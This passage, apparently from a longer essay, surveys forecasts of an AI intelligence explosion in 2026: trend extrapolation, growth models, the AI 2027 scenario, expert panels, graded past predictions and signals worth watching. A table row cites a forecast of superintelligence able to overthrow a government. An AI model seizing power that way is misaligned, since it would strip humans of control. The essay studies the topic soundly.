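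Vinge's claim is most convincing for the discoveries themselves. People could foresee that AI would do well at mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but nobody could have said which of OpenAI's 4,000 problems its model would solve. The order of discoveries can affect how dangerous they are. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that becomes good at biology before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Even a forecaster who correctly predicted the date and speed of an explosion might not know whether the virus or the vaccine would come first.

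### Trends, models, scenarios and panels

Extending a trend requires the fewest assumptions. Chan and colleagues extend a recent trend in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every three months. They find that by mid-2028 AI could do tasks that take a human expert several months, which would include many AI research projects.

The forecaster still has to decide which point on the trend matters. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered the requirement to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. With horizons doubling every four months, that change brings the date forward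 by about half a year.

By August the same forecasters considered this a huge weakness of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it's unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They track the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. If this excess doubles at regular intervals, an uplift of 2 becomes 3, then 5, then 9. Uplift is closer than a test score to what drives the loop, but most estimates come from engineers, who tend to exaggerate it.

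Growth models include the feedback loop explicitly, so they can project a change in a trend before it happens. But they need values for quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how far labour can replace compute. Their forecasts can therefore look precise while depending mostly on guesses, as in the 17-month example.

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025. It follows AI companies from 2025 to the end of 2027 and places the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. Scenario writers have to say how chips, revenue, research and politics fit together, and they make many claims that others can check. But a detailed story is unlikely to come true exactly, even if every part of it is likely. If it contained 20 independent claims, each with a 90%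 chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only 12%.

Expert panels combine many people's judgments, which cancels out some individual mistakes but not shared ones. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a poll of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Their records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, so they are good evidence of careful judgment but weaker evidence that superforecasters can predict a kind of growth that has never happened before. Panels also go out of date quickly when the facts are changing. This one took place in April and May, before OpenAI's October proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

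### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled led many forecasters to bring their dates forward. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The arithmetic can work like Solomonoff's speed explosion. If the pace doubles with every equal step of progress and the latest doubling took a year, the next takes six months, the one after takes three, and the series ends within another year. If the pace instead stayed at its new level, the coming year would bring two years of progress at the old rate, which is a large gain but probably not enough to reach superintelligence.

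Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, focused on a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They tried several methods:

- Extending Anthropic staff's own estimates of their uplift gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D is automated gives late 2027.
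- Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027.
- Their growth model gives a median of February 2027, once they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate.

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. Their agreement is also less impressive than it seems, because most of them depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. The February date has another weakness, which is that before METR's report, the model very rarely produced histories like the ones Lifland and colleagues kept. Discarding the rest is reasonable if the model is basically right and only some of its settings were wrong, but it won't help if the model lacks something important. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by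 only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

Others gave their views in interviews and essays. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo discussed the odds with Ege Erdil, an economist of AI research who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*. Patel gave his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes from a November report by the news site Digg. It concerns "Minimal AGI", by which Legg means artificial general intelligence that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

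| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
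| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
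| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Legg's milestone is close to Bowden's machine of ordinary ability, and a company could reach it well before any AI outperformed the best researchers. A superhuman AI researcher might still be poor at law or medicine. The panel also gave its dates assuming that the event happens this century, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be.

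But definitions can't explain everything, and the forecasters also disagree about what will happen. AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all office work. The event that Lifland and colleagues put at 35–65% before 2028 is therefore at least roughly as demanding as the one that the panel's median expert expects in 2050. Part of the disagreement may come from when the forecasts were made. Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, and that he changed his mind over three months. The panel's members might also give earlier dates now.

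Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he also gives about a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029. These estimates are consistent for someone who thinks that a fast loop is fairly unlikely and that progress will take much longer without one. Erdil's view is closer to two separate forecasts, one for each case, and a single date would hide this.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds a similar split behind many arguments about risk. Some people expect human-level AI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. Cotra suggests asking them to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each calendar year. Two people who agree that AI will reach this point in 2028 might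 answer "two" and "a hundred", and so expect very different futures.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also separates the date when AI takes over AI research from the date when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year, which he considers only a possibility.

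### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts made shortly before METR's assessment were mostly too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a twofold speed-up, but Lifland and colleagues put AI's part of it at about 1.7, which is the fairer figure to compare with his forecast. That is a gain of 70%, more than twice the 30% at the top of Greenblatt's range. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, so his forecast could still be nearly right.

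A year earlier, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, so progress had sped up but without a great jump.

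On 14 January, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 80% confidence that it would be below about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. It also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, each of which would take a person more than eight hours. In March, about seven weeks after the first guess, Cotra raised it to over 100 hours. Cotra had a good record, having come third among more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Nobody can score the new guess properly, because METR no longer trusts its measurements above 16 hours.

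The growth model behind Lifland and colleagues' forecasts also did badly. In August 2026, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which produced the fastest progress. Such an unlikely event can happen even if the model is sound, but it is a good reason to suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

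The estimates changed quickly. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and concluded that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast. At the time, the same growth model with its default settings put the start of an explosion about two years away. If AI's contribution really rose from 1.2 to 1.7 within about six months, the extra speed grew from 20% to 70%, a 3.5-fold increase. But the spring estimate may have been too low, or the autumn one too high.

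Mowshowitz thinks people should have been less surprised, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report. Outsiders had reason to discount such claims, because the developers in METR's trial had badly misjudged their own speed. But some forecasters may have ignored the claims entirely instead of adjusting for the bias.

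*AI 2027* is easier to score because it contains so many claims tied to specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded its predictions for 2025.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October |
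| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Correct |
| Coding agents begin to work more like employees than assistants | Fairly accurate |

Across all the measurable predictions, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, so it counts in their favour that they published each grade and reported being too optimistic overall. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used, because the one they published contained an error. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory that their model actually implied.

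*AI 2027* has AI go from automating coding to superintelligence in a year. At 65% of the predicted pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume that the ratio of actual to predicted pace stays constant, but a feedback loop could change it. By November 2026, the AI-driven speed-up was about five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland and colleagues, though that comparison relies on METR's estimate for one company.

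The most important claims in *AI 2027* are still untested, because they concern 2027. A scenario can get revenue and benchmark scores right and still be wrong about whether automated research accelerates. The grades for 2025 are therefore decent evidence that *AI 2027* reflects a good understanding of the AI industry, but they do not test its account of an intelligence explosion.

Over longer periods, forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The period Vinge predicted does not end until 2030. Legg wrote at the end of 2011 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2028 on average, and he has hardly had to change the date. But among all the people who made such forecasts, a few would have picked a plausible date by luck.

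### What should move a forecast

An observation should change a forecast of an explosion only if its probability depends on whether an explosion is coming. Another benchmark record is likely either way, so it should hardly change anyone's forecast. If a result is three times as likely when an explosion is coming, someone who started at 20%, like Erdil, should move to 43%, and someone who started at 50% should move to 75%. A second independent result of the same strength should move them to 69% and 90%.

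| Observation | Expect an explosion sooner if | Expect it later, or not at all, if |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress when compute for experiments stays on its old trend | The faster pace continues | Progress falls back to its old pace |
| Time to cut training costs by 10%, again and again, on fixed hardware | Each cut takes less time | Each cut takes longer |
| Gain in research productivity per point of the capabilities index | It passes about 15% | It stays near 9% |
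| Technical advances that AI makes without people | They include new research directions | They remain mostly coding and tuning |
| Generation time | It keeps falling | It stays at about three months |
| Pace of progress at other leading companies | Outside assessments also find that it has doubled | They find a much smaller change |
| Price of renting AI chips | It rises even as chips improve | It resumes its usual fall |

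The first two observations are the most useful because they come closest to testing the loop. Companies already have most of the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. There are no public figures for how much leading companies spend on running AI for research.

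Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey. A company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve almost nothing, millions of AI researchers might not achieve much either. The answers would be opinions, but managers who divide these resources for a living may judge the effects of having more of them better than they judge their own productivity.

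Chip prices have the advantage that companies can't easily exaggerate them. If AI workers become very valuable, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. Todd reports that renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour in spring 2026 and that one chip could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. A human office worker in the United States costs about $50 an hour, so the rental price has plenty of room to rise. The price of compute had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it had just risen by 30% in four months. This rise is weak evidence by itself, because a chip shortage or the popularity of coding agents could also have caused it.

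Progress on research that calls for judgment would be stronger evidence of a feedback loop than higher scores on coding tests. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models still couldn't design useful new tests of AI systems. If a model soon learned to do this well, one of the main reasons to expect people to be a bottleneck would weaken. If several new generations of models became much better at coding but still couldn't design such tests, people would probably remain a bottleneck for longer.

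A missed date would be poor evidence against the feedback loop if companies had slowed down on purpose. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do that (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The forecasts of Christiano and of Lifland and colleagues assume no such slowdown. If one happens, calendar dates will no longer test their predictions, and forecasters will have to compare them with AI progress per unit of research effort instead.
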